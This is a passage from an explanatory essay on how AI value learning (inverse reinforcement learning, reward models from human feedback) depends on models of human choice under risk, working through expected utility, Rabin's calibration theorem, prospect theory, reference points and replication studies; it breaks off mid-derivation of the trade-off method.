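# Using models of human choice under risk to learn what people want from AI systems

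## Why learning values from choices needs a model of risk taking

Value learning methods let an AI system infer what people want from their behaviour or judgements. The system usually stores the result as a reward function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Standard training methods can then search for behaviour that scores well, so mistakes in the numbers lead to mistakes in what the system does.

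In chess, a programmer can set the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and a program can learn superhuman play from that by playing against itself. The reward is harder to specify for household chores. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat an example from earlier research that nobody can say offhand which reward function would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Even a reward that looks obvious can leave things out. Rawat and Rust cite racing programs that engineers rewarded for lap time. The programs matched human speed but handled the car in a fundamentally different way from human drivers.

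Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead looks for a reward function that would make sense of observed behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. They used the trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the fitted function improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

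Chatbot developers do something similar, using judgements instead of trips. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers fit a reward function to those marks, then train the model further to give answers that score well.

### The usual choice model

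Nobody can observe values directly, so all these methods need a choice model, which is an assumed rule for how a person's values produce their choices. The learner uses this rule to infer the person's values from their choices. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the person chooses perfectly, is "Boltzmann-rational", or follows a close mathematical relative of Boltzmann rationality.

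Perfect choice is a fragile assumption, because people sometimes pick the worse option, and a learner that ruled out slips would have to read each one as a statement of values. Boltzmann-rational choice, or noisy-rational choice in plainer language, leaves room for them. For two options A and B the rule is

P(A over B) = σ(β(V(A) − V(B)))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that the person picks A when offered both, and V(A) and V(B) are the values of the two options to that person. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 when z is zero and approaches 1 as z grows. The parameter β, which is zero or more, sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person picks each option half the time, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. If A is worth 1 more than B, a person picks A about 73 per cent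 of the time with β = 1 and about 95 per cent with β = 3.

A learner uses this formula in reverse, to infer values from choices. If someone picks A over B 73 times out of 100, the learner concludes that β(V(A) − V(B)) is about 1. Without further assumptions, it can't separate β from the difference in value. It also can't tell where zero lies, because adding ten to both values doesn't change their difference. Zeng and colleagues note that the reward function becomes unique only once someone fixes the reward of a reference option.

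The rule for two options is also called the Bradley–Terry model, and economists call it the logit model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) lists applications of the rule in psychology, economics and AI, and builds on it a single framework for learning from many kinds of human feedback. The rule is appealing partly because its formula follows from a simple account of choice. When choosing, the person perceives each option's value plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the larger total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a certain skewed bell curve (the Gumbel distribution), this account gives exactly that formula.

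Researchers agree less about what the disturbance represents. Rawat and Rust explain that economists mostly treat it as something the person knows and the observer doesn't, so a choice that looks odd to the observer was right for the person. An influential Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning from 2007 treats it as error. The formula has the same form either way, but a system meant to help should presumably respect the odd choice under the first interpretation and disregard it under the second.

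Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, when they attend to a different feature in each comparison. No assignment of values to the three options can reproduce those preferences. They add that no single reward function describes a pool of labellers who disagree with each other.

So far, only the choice itself has been uncertain. Suppose now that A is a gamble, meaning an option whose outcomes have stated probabilities. The formula then needs a single V for the whole gamble. The models that Rawat and Rust survey typically average the rewards of the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. This is a specific assumption about how people take risks, though it is rarely named. Their framework includes rewards, beliefs about what will happen, a discount on the future and the size of the noise, but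 no separate component for how a person responds to chance.

A learner can also acquire a model of risk taking by accident. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues published an early method for finding the most random distribution over whole journeys that still matched the data. It counted randomness from chance events in the world as well as from the person's own choices. Rawat and Rust observe that this biased the model towards showing the person as risk-seeking wherever the world was uncertain. A 2010 version removed the bias by counting only the randomness in the person's choices.

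### What lies behind one choice

Marta and Owen live on the same street and work in the same building. The motorway takes 30 minutes, or 70 if there is a jam, which happens one morning in five. The back road always takes 40. Both prefer shorter journeys, so they rank the three outcomes the same way, and both know how likely a jam is. Owen takes the motorway, but Marta takes the back road.

Owen's choice is easy to explain if he minds every extra minute equally. The back road adds ten minutes for certain, while the motorway has a one-in-five chance of adding forty, which averages eight.

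Marta might find long delays disproportionately bad, perhaps because a 70-minute journey makes her miss the start of a shift. If the 40-minute delay is more than five times as bad for her as the 10-minute one, the back road is the better choice, and she and Owen differ in their **values**.

Or she might value minutes just as Owen does, know the odds as well as he does, and still give the jam more weight than one in five. If she weighs it as though its chance were three in ten, she treats the motorway as having an average delay of twelve minutes and avoids it. In that case, she differs from Owen in how she handles chance. **Risk attitude** is the broad term for a person's disposition to accept or avoid a gamble compared with a sure outcome equal to its average. Marta is averse to risk in travel time, since she prefers a certain 40 minutes to a gamble that averages 38. But that label fits her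 whether the cause is the missed shift or the extra weight on the jam, and learning her values requires distinguishing between the two.

An observer who didn't know that the two agree on the odds would also have to consider **beliefs**. If Marta had Owen's values but believed that jams come one morning in three, she would take the back road. The last possible explanation is **error**. If Marta is just like Owen but chooses noisily, with β at 0.25 per minute, she takes the motorway, which is two minutes better, only about 62 per cent of the time. On the other mornings she takes the back road by mistake.

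A navigation app that records only her route can't tell which of the four possibilities is true, and they call for different advice. If she is afraid of missing her shift, the app should keep her on the back road on working days but perhaps not on Sundays. If she has the odds wrong, it should tell her the correct odds. If she took the back road by mistake, it should suggest the motorway.

More data helps with some of this. If Marta takes the back road on 19 mornings out of 20, noise of that size is a poor explanation. But repeating the choice at the same odds doesn't separate the other causes, so the learner has to assume some of them to infer the rest. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and infer the rewards. It is also possible to assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which it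 was safe to assume a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so researchers could infer what the players believed about their chances from the direction of their serves.

Assumptions of this sort can be wrong, and a choice model is misspecified when it differs from how the person really chooses. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that both of their fields assume rationality. A program that beats every human at chess is fair evidence that humans don't optimise perfectly. Yet they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who choose imperfectly, or on telling whether the cause is an inability to optimise or mistaken beliefs.

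### Why gambles carry more information than rankings

Asking people only about sure things, to avoid risky choices, shows how they rank outcomes but not how much they prefer one to another. Marta's ranking of 30, 40 and 70 minutes doesn't show whether 40 is nearly as good as 30 or nearly as bad as 70, and the best route depends on which is true.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that the same gap affects the training of language models. In their example, one model does slightly better on two prompts out of three, by 0.2 units each, while the other avoids a dangerous medical error on the third, worth 100 units. Counting wins favors the first model, even though the second is better overall. They prove that no algorithm that knows only which response won each comparison, however many comparisons it has, can reliably find the model its developer would most prefer.

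The noisy-rational formula uses how often people choose one option over another to estimate how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum argue that these estimates are often wrong. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling slip to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both frequencies are close to 100 per cent, so the formula gives the two improvements equal weight. Frequency measures how reliably people can tell which option is better, which may not match how much better it is.

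Their own remedy is to measure preferences in money. They asked five labellers how much they would pay for the better answer, across about 25,000 pairs, though nobody actually paid. On pairs held back from training, a model trained on these amounts predicted them with a squared error 56 per cent lower than a model trained on wins and losses. This is encouraging, but the comparison favoured the first model, because only that model had trained on the kind of number it was tested on.

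Choices between gambles offer an older route to the distances. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, then there is a utility function u over outcomes such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (the average of the utilities, each weighted by its probability). The conditions are these:

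- The person can compare any two gambles.
- The comparisons never run in circles.
- If one gamble is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

The function u is fixed except for its zero and its unit. The same is true of temperature scales. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

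Marta's three journeys are enough to show how the measurement works. Give the best outcome, 30 minutes, a utility of 1, and the worst, 70 minutes, a utility of 0. These two numbers are free choices. Then offer her a certain 40 minutes against a motorway that takes 30 minutes with probability p and 70 otherwise, and vary p until she no longer cares which she gets. Say this happens at p = 0.9. The two options must then have equal expected utility, so

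u(40) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Owen, who counts every minute the same, becomes indifferent at p = 0.75, so his u(40) is 0.75. He and Marta rank the journey times the same way, but the gambles show that the step from 70 minutes to 40 is worth nine times the step from 40 to 30 for Marta and three times for Owen. Multiplying all of Marta's numbers by 100 and subtracting 50 doesn't change her ratio. The scale can also predict choices in gambles that nobody has observed. If roadworks end and jams fall to one morning in eight, Marta should stay on the back road, because the chance of avoiding a jam is 0.875, which is less than her u(40) of 0.9. At one morning in twelve, she should switch.

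A learner needs this to act in an uncertain world, where it must constantly weigh a small chance of something bad against a likely modest gain. The choice model also matters most here. The figure of 0.9 measures Marta's values only if she weighs probabilities at face value. Suppose she really values a 40-minute journey at 0.75, as Owen does, but treats a 0.9 chance of a clear road as if it were 0.75. She would be indifferent at the same point. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, people distort probabilities in roughly this way. A system that ignored this possibility would conclude that sparing Marta a long delay was worth nine times as much to her as the smaller saving, when it was really worth three times as much.

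A more accurate choice model could help fix this, but it may not be enough. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a replacement for the noisy-rational rule, argues that a model that can't explain behaviour even when the reward is known can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone. But Rawat and Rust mention a trivial "reward function", the logarithm of how often the person takes each action, that reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly and isn't what the person wants.

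Whether to build prospect theory or a rival model into a value learner therefore depends on whether the model accurately describes how people choose when outcomes are uncertain, and whether a learner that uses it ends up closer to what people want.

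## The theories: expected utility, the S-shaped value function and prospect theory

Each theory in this section assigns a gamble a single number, V, which is the input to the noisy-rational formula. The theories differ on whether utility depends on a person's total wealth or on gains and losses, and on whether people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities.

### Utility of wealth

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player gets one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The game can last any number of tosses, and each possible length adds half a ducat to the average payout. The average is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

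Bernoulli's explanation was that an extra ducat matters less to people who already have many. He took the value of a small gain to be inversely proportional to current wealth, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. If a person has wealth w, and a gamble changes it by x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

V = p₁u(w + x₁) + p₂u(w + x₂) + …, with u(w) = ln(w)

By his calculation, the game is worth only about four ducats to someone who owns a hundred.

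In expected utility theory, a person's attitude to risk depends only on the shape of u. The logarithm is concave, meaning its graph gets flatter as wealth grows, and a concave u makes a person averse to risk. Consider someone with $10,000 who faces an even chance of winning or losing $5,000. The average of ln(15,000) and ln(5,000) is ln(8,660), so the gamble is as good to her as having $8,660 for certain. She would give up as much as $1,340 to avoid a bet that costs nothing on average. If u were a straight line, she would be indifferent to the bet, and if it were convex, getting steeper as wealth grows, she would want it.

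### Curves with bends in them

Many people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, although both cost more than they pay out on average. A utility curve that is concave everywhere explains the insurance but not the tickets. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage kept expected utility but proposed a curve that is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at high wealth. Someone on the lower concave part will insure against a large loss and will also pay for a small chance of a prize big enough to carry her across the convex part. Friedman and Savage thought of such a gain as a move into a higher social class.

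Harry Markowitz pointed out in 1952 that people in the middle of this curve should be glad to stake a large part of their wealth on a fair coin toss, and they don't seem to be. He had also informally asked people about other gambles, and found that they tend to prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 to 10 cents for sure, but $1 million for sure to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million. He therefore measured utility from a person's present wealth. His curve is convex for small gains and concave for large ones, concave for small losses and convex for large ones, and steeper for losses than for gains. Prospect theory, published 27 years later, also measures value from a reference point and has a steeper curve for losses, but its S-shaped curve bends the opposite way from Markowitz's for small amounts.

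Adding more bends to the utility curve doesn't solve the problem, according to Fehr-Duda and Epper's review, *Probability and Risk* (2012). People go from seeking risk to avoiding it as the probability of winning rises, and they do this at many sizes of prize, so no placement of the bends can explain the pattern. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts, and worked out which sure amount each student found as good as each gamble. The median was $36 for an even chance of $100, and $52 for a 75 per cent chance of it. Under expected utility, if u(0) is 0 and u(100) is 1, then u(36) must be 0.5 and u(52) must be 0.75. But the median for a 90 per cent chance of $50 was $37, so u(37) must be nine-tenths of u(50). The curve can therefore rise by at most 0.075 between $37 and $50, and the remaining rise of at least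 0.175 has to fit between $36 and $37 and between $50 and $52. These are medians, so they needn't describe any one student, but it's hard to believe that anybody's utility for money rises this unevenly.

### The Allais choices

A strange enough curve could still fit those numbers, but in 1953 Maurice Allais found choices that no curve can fit. In the version that Fehr-Duda and Epper use, people choose between $1 million for certain and a 98 per cent chance of $5 million, and most take the certain million. They then choose between a 1 per cent chance of $1 million and a 0.98 per cent chance of $5 million, and most take the chance of $5 million.

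Set the utility of winning nothing at zero. The two choices then require

u(1 million) > 0.98 × u(5 million)

0.01 × u(1 million) < 0.0098 × u(5 million)

Multiplying the second line by 100 gives the opposite of the first. A learner that assumed expected utility would get two contradictory measurements of the same person's values. The later pair of gambles is the earlier pair mixed with a 99 per cent chance of nothing, so people who switch violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition that such mixing does not change which gamble a person prefers.

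Mistaken beliefs about the odds can't explain this kind of switch either, as a variant by Tversky and Kahneman shows. They offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index, without stating any probabilities. One option paid $25,000 regardless of the change. The other paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more than 35. In a second problem, the options were the same except that both paid nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. Within each problem, both options paid the same in that case, so it shouldn't have affected the choice, whatever a manager believed about the market. But 68 per cent chose the safer option in the first problem and 77 per cent chose the riskier one in the second, with 53 per cent doing both.

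Fehr-Duda and Epper suggest the cause may be fear of disappointment, since missing a nearly certain $5 million would hurt far more than missing a long shot at it. If that feeling is part of the outcome, the switch might be rational, though philosophers dispute this. But winning nothing would then have different utilities in different gambles, so a learner couldn't estimate its utility from one gamble and apply it to another.

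### Rabin's calibration theorem

Allais used enormous prizes, but Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) raises a different problem that begins with small ones. Suppose that Marta, the commuter who avoids the motorway, would turn down an even chance to win $110 or lose $100 at any level of wealth, which seems like ordinary caution. If she maximises expected utility with a concave utility of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning *any* amount of money.

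The proof begins with Marta's refusal of the bet, which implies that winning $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would remove. The average dollar in the $110 above her present wealth is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the average dollar in the $100 below it. Because the curve is concave, dollars further down are worth at least as much, so the same limit holds when we compare the $110 above with the whole $110 below. She refuses the bet at every level of wealth, so if we divide wealth into $110 steps, each is worth at most 10/11 of the one below it.

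Call the value of the first step up 1. All the steps above her, without end, are then worth at most

1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11

Successive $110 losses lower her utility by at least 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.331, and so on. Nine of them, or $990, lower it by at least 14.9 in total, which is more than any win could make up for. The same arithmetic implies that a dollar would be worth nearly 14,000 times less to her after she became $11,000 richer.

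So nobody has a utility curve like this, and ordinary curves wouldn't make Marta refuse the bet, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough range. With Bernoulli's logarithm and $10,000 in the bank, she would value the $110/$100 bet at about $4.45, slightly less than its $5 average, and would take it.

The theorem assumes that she refuses the bet over a wide range of wealth and that u is a function of wealth. Schechter (2006), in another paper called *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports a reply by Cox and Sadiraj that the problem disappears if utility attaches to income instead. This is correct, but the same final wealth can then have different utilities depending on where the person started, which gives up much of what Bernoulli proposed. Changing how the theory treats probabilities may not solve the problem by itself, since Safra and Segal (2008), in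 *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. In the theory, a person first frames a choice and then values each option. Framing includes settling on a **reference point**, the level from which she counts outcomes as gains or losses. Kahneman and Tversky had no formal theory of framing, so their formulas cover only the valuation.

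Outcomes in the theory are changes, written x, with zero at the reference point. The 1992 value function is

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)^η, if x is less than zero

With α and η between 0 and 1, the curve is concave for gains and convex for losses, so it looks like a leaning S. Both halves reflect the idea that people are less sensitive to changes further from the reference point. The difference between $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between $1,010 and $1,020, whether the money is won or lost. The number λ measures **loss aversion**. If λ is above 1 and α and η are equal, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size.

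One of Tversky and Kahneman's tests shows why they wanted a reference point. Students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger amount. The median student wanted the larger amount to be $112, which meant winning $62 more in return for risking $30 more. The researchers then added $70 to the three fixed amounts, which turned every outcome into a gain. Now the median student wanted only $29 more in the good case in return for $30 less in the bad one. An extra $70 barely changes anyone's total wealth, but it moved the gambles away from the reference point, where gains turn into losses.

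Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with weights. The 1992 weighting function for gains is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the function for losses, w⁻, has the same form with δ in place of γ. At γ = 1 the weight is just the probability. Below 1, down to the values that Tversky and Kahneman found, the graph is steep near 0 and near 1 and shallow in the middle. They explain it by diminishing sensitivity again, this time from the two boundaries of impossibility and certainty. With γ at 0.61, raising the chance of a prize from nothing to 10 per cent adds 0.19 to its weight, and raising it from 90 per cent to certainty adds 0.29, but going from 30 to 40 per cent adds only 0.05.

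Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each of their 25 students separately. The median values were 0.88 for both α and η, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. They meant these numbers as a compact description of their data and trusted the general shapes more. They warned that fitting a particular formula tests the theory and the formula together. The weighting function worked reasonably well for probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent. Outside that range, people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it altogether, so the formula is least reliable for rare disasters.

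The estimates don't even reproduce the Allais choices. The weights allow both choices only if $5 million is worth between about 1.01 and 1.15 times as much as $1 million. With α at 0.88, the value function makes it worth 4.1 times as much, so the model predicts that people take the gamble both times. The curve was fitted to gambles involving hundreds of dollars at most, and there's little reason to expect it to work for millions.

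### Weights that depend on rank

The 1979 version applied the weighting function to each probability separately, which can overvalue gambles with many outcomes. Suppose a gamble has ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92 and so on up to $100. Each 10 per cent chance gets a weight of about 0.19, so the ten weights add up to 1.86. With the 1992 curve, the gamble comes out nearly 1.8 times as valuable as a certain $100, even though it can never pay more than $100. To rule out such choices, Kahneman and Tversky originally had to assume that people discard obviously worse options before valuing the rest.

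The 1992 version, **cumulative prospect theory**, avoids this by applying the function to the chance of doing *at least* this well. John Quiggin had proposed the method for known probabilities in 1982. The weight of a gain x is

π(x) = w⁺(probability of x or better) − w⁺(probability of better than x)

For losses, the calculation starts from the worst outcome and uses w⁻, with "worse" in place of "better". The gamble's value is the sum of π(x)v(x) over all its outcomes.

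Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with the roll of a die. If the number is even, the player receives that many dollars, and if it is odd, she pays that many. Each outcome has a probability of 0.167. With the median estimates, winning $6 has a weight of w⁺(1/6), or 0.24, winning $4 has a weight of w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6), or 0.10, and winning $2 has a weight of 0.08. Losing $5 has a weight of 0.23, losing $3 has 0.12, and losing $1 has 0.10. The extreme outcomes count for more than their probability and the ones near the middle for less. Fehr-Duda and Epper are therefore right to warn against the common summary that people overweight small probabilities, since in this theory whether they do depends on where the outcome ranks. Experimenters have since tested whether rank matters in this way.

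If a gamble has only gains or only losses, its weights always add up to 1, which removes the problem of the ten prizes. The weights can add up to more or less than 1 when a gamble has both gains and losses, as with the die, where they add up to about 0.87.

### The fourfold pattern

The students in the 1992 experiment mostly avoided risk when a gain was likely and sought it when a loss was likely. But they sought risk when a gain was unlikely, as people do when they buy a lottery ticket, and avoided it when a loss was unlikely, as people do when they buy insurance. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four parts of it.

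The S-shaped value function can produce only half of the pattern. A curve that is concave for gains and convex for losses makes people avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses at *every* probability. The table compares the students' median answers for four gambles with two calculations from the 1992 estimates. One uses the curve with ordinary probabilities, and the other adds the weights. λ has no effect here because each gamble and its matching sure amount are either both gains or both losses.

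| Gamble | Average | Students' median | S-shaped curve alone | Curve and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $3 | $10 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $94 | $77 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$3 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$94 | −$83 |

For the unlikely outcomes, the curve alone predicts answers on the opposite side of the average from the students' answers. For the likely ones it predicts the correct side, but only about a dollar from the average, while the students' answers were $11 or more away. The weights account for nearly all of the students' departure from the average. A 5 per cent chance of winning gets a weight of 0.13, which is enough to outweigh the effect of the curve, and a 95 per cent chance gets 0.79.

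The students received $25 whatever they chose, so they may not have taken the questions seriously. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing by Kachelmeier and Shehata, who could afford to pay participants about three times their normal monthly income in a session. Even at those stakes, people on average priced a 5 per cent chance of a prize at three times its average payout.

### One gamble worked by hand

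Prospect theory can now take on the bet that caused Rabin's problem, an even chance to win $110 or lose $100. Marta's reference point is her present wealth, so refusing the bet has a value of zero. With the median estimates:

- The gain has a value of 110^0.88, or 62.6, and a weight of w⁺(0.5), or 0.421. It contributes 26.3.
- The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or −129.5, and a weight of w⁻(0.5), or 0.454. It contributes −58.8.

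The total is −32.5, so she refuses. The value function converts dollars into subjective value nonlinearly, so this total is equivalent to a certain loss of about $21, not $32.50.

Switching the parts of the theory on and off shows which of them is responsible.

| Parts in use | Gain | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the plain average) | 55.0 | −50.0 | +5.0 |
| Curvature | 31.3 | −28.8 | +2.5 |
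| Weighting | 46.3 | −45.4 | +0.9 |
| Curvature and weighting | 26.3 | −26.1 | +0.2 |
| Loss aversion | 55.0 | −112.5 | −57.5 |
| All three | 26.3 | −58.8 | −32.5 |

Curvature and weighting together make the bet less attractive but still just worth taking. The model predicts refusal only when loss aversion is included. Weighting has little effect because both outcomes are equally likely, and curvature has little effect because the two amounts are so similar. For a 5 per cent chance of a large prize, both would matter more than loss aversion, as the previous table shows.

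Marta's refusal no longer has absurd consequences. Because α and η are equal, multiplying all the amounts in a gamble by ten scales the value of its gains and losses by the same factor. The estimates imply that she needs a possible gain of about $274 to risk $100, and therefore about $2,740 to risk $1,000, which is cautious but not unreasonable. The students were less cautious than this. When Tversky and Kahneman asked them directly what gain would make up for an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202. A system that used the published medians unadjusted would overstate how much these students disliked this kind of bet.

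### Where the reference point comes from

All of these calculations use present wealth as the reference point, but the formulas don't require it. Moving the reference point can turn a gain into a loss, so anyone who fits prospect theory to choices must either assume a reference point or find a rule that sets it.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, propose that the reference point is what the person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 experiences a loss, even if she had no salary before. Someone who misses a concert she had planned to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, although neither has lost anything she owned. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge that most researchers use the status quo as the reference point instead, and that experiments seem to support this choice. But people probably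 expected the status quo to continue in virtually all of those experiments, so the results fit both views.

The two views make different predictions about markets. In the laboratory, people who have just received an object tend to want more for it than others will pay, as if selling it were a loss. If expectations set the reference point, shopkeepers shouldn't behave this way, because they expect to sell their stock and would instead feel a loss when a sale falls through.

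In their model, the utility of an outcome c, given a reference level r, is

u(c|r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here m is ordinary utility from having the outcome, and μ is a function like prospect theory's v, steeper for losses than for gains. The formula includes m so that it captures how much people care about what they have, as well as how it compares with what they expected. If the person expected a gamble, she compares what she gets with everything she might have got, and averages the comparisons. Someone who wins $50 in a lottery that could have paid $0 or $100 feels partly lucky and partly unlucky. For simplicity, Kőszegi and Rabin leave out probability weighting.

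Expectations also have to be realistic. Marta can't expect to refuse a bet that she knows she will accept when the time comes. Kőszegi and Rabin call a choice a *personal equilibrium* if expecting to make it leads a person to make it. There can be more than one, as with the $110/$100 bet. To keep the numbers simple, let m be the amount of money in dollars, and let μ add the size of any gain and subtract 2.25 times the size of any loss.

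If Marta expected no bet, refusing gives her 0. Accepting gives her 5 from the average winnings, plus 55 for the chance of a gain, minus 112.5 for the chance of a loss, a total of −52.5, so she refuses. If she expected to take the bet, accepting gives her −60.6, because she compares either result with the one she might have had. Refusing gives her −73.8, because the relief of not losing $100 doesn't make up for giving up the chance of winning $110, so she accepts.

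Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people choose the equilibrium with the highest utility if they can, so Marta would plan to refuse. *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* applies the model to money more generally. The model predicts that people facing a surprise risk behave as in classic prospect theory and dislike paying to insure against a loss. If they anticipate both the risk and the chance to insure, they are averse to the risk even at small stakes. If they already expected to take a risk, they are less averse to it and to any added risks.

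Kőszegi and Rabin admit that much of this still depends on judgement, including how recent an expectation must be to count. The difficulty is greater for someone trying to learn Marta's values. Her m and μ are the same in both cases, but she refuses the bet in one and accepts it in the other. The only difference is what she expected beforehand, which a record of her choices doesn't usually include.

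## Replications: do the classic patterns and the S-shape hold up?

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on how students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States answered 20 written problems. No problem had more than 141 respondents, and nobody won or lost money. Many well-known psychology findings first reported from samples of this size have since failed to replicate.

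### The 1979 problems in 19 countries

In July and August 2019, an international team gave 17 of the problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They rescaled the amounts to local incomes. The original 3,000 Israeli pounds was roughly a month's income for a typical household, so it became about $6,000 for Americans. The money was imaginary, as in 1979. The participants answered online, and two-thirds of them had been to university.

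The case for prospect theory rests mainly on pairs of problems. In one pair, people choose between an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000, then between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. As with the Allais choices, the second problem only scales down both chances of winning, here by a factor of four, so someone who follows expected utility theory would choose the same prize both times. In 2019, most people took the certain 3,000 in the first problem, but choices in the second were evenly split.

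The team counted a result as replicated if it was statistically significant and in the same direction as in 1979. With all countries pooled, 16 of the 17 problems (94 per cent) and 12 of the 13 pairs replicated. The 16 include one problem on which people had no clear preference either time. Without it, 15 of 16 replicated.

The problem that failed to replicate was the choice between a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. In 1979, 65 per cent of people preferred the chance of 4,000, but only 51 per cent did in 2019. The pair that failed to replicate compares this problem with a version in which the amounts are losses. It tests the **reflection effect**, the reversal of people's preferences when gains become losses. In 2019, 51 per cent chose the larger, less likely amount in each version. The team argued that people had no preference to reverse, which seems fair.

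The reflection effect was also weak for two pairs. A pair with chances of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent replicated in 84 per cent of the countries, and a pair that sets a 0.1 per cent chance of 5,000 against a certain 5 replicated in only 63 per cent. The other ten pairs replicated in every country. Both weaker pairs use tiny probabilities, where the weighting formula is least reliable, so they may be poor evidence about the value function.

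When each country is counted separately, 77 per cent of the effects were also smaller than in 1979. A third of the participants had already heard of loss aversion, but this made little difference to their answers. Perhaps the original effects were partly due to chance, since small samples often produce exaggerated effects.

These results describe majorities, but a value learner needs to know about one person. The team also looked at how each participant answered both problems in a pair. Expected utility could account for 44 per cent of these pairs of answers, and prospect theory for 91 per cent. But prospect theory allows three of the four possible ways to answer a pair, including the two that expected utility allows, so random answers would fit it 75 per cent of the time. The direction in which people departed from expected utility is better evidence, because they went the way prospect theory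 predicts about five times as often as the opposite way (47 per cent of all pairs against 9 per cent).

Still, a typical person shows only some of the patterns. The most common number of switches per person in the direction prospect theory predicts was five. Another team tested nine of the classic departures from expected utility in a single country, mostly on people who were weak with numbers. The most common number per person was two, and nobody showed all nine. A learner that predicted every classic pattern in Marta's choices would probably be wrong.

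None of the 17 problems has a possible gain and a possible loss in the same gamble, so the replication didn't test loss aversion, and neither did the original. In *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, Collins quotes the psychologist Eldad Yechiam, who pointed out that Kahneman and Tversky argued strongly for loss aversion in 1979 without reporting any experiments to support it.

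### Measuring the curve without a formula

The reflection effect isn't proof of the S-shape either, because probability weighting can also produce it. In one of the 1979 problems, people imagine having received 1,000 and choose between an even chance of another 1,000 and a certain 500. In the other, they imagine having received 2,000 and choose between an even chance of losing 1,000 and a certain loss of 500. The final amounts are the same in both problems, but most people take the certain gain in the first and gamble on the loss in the second. An S-shaped curve explains this, but so does a straight one if people give an even chance a weight below one half, as in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

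Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published a way around the problem in 1996, called the trade-off method. Suppose a researcher asks Marta for the amount x₁ that would make these two gambles equally good:

- an even chance of $100 or $20
- an even chance of x₁ or $0

She says $130, so raising the larger prize by $30 makes up for losing the smaller one. The researcher then replaces the $100 with her answer, and asks which x₂ would make an even chance of x₂ or $0 as good as an even chance of $130 or $20. Write π for the weight that Marta gives to the larger prize, which leaves 1 − π for the smaller. Her two answers mean that

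π(v(130) − v(100)) = (1 − π)(v(20) − v(0))

π(v(x₂) − v(130)) = (1 − π)(v(20) − v(0))

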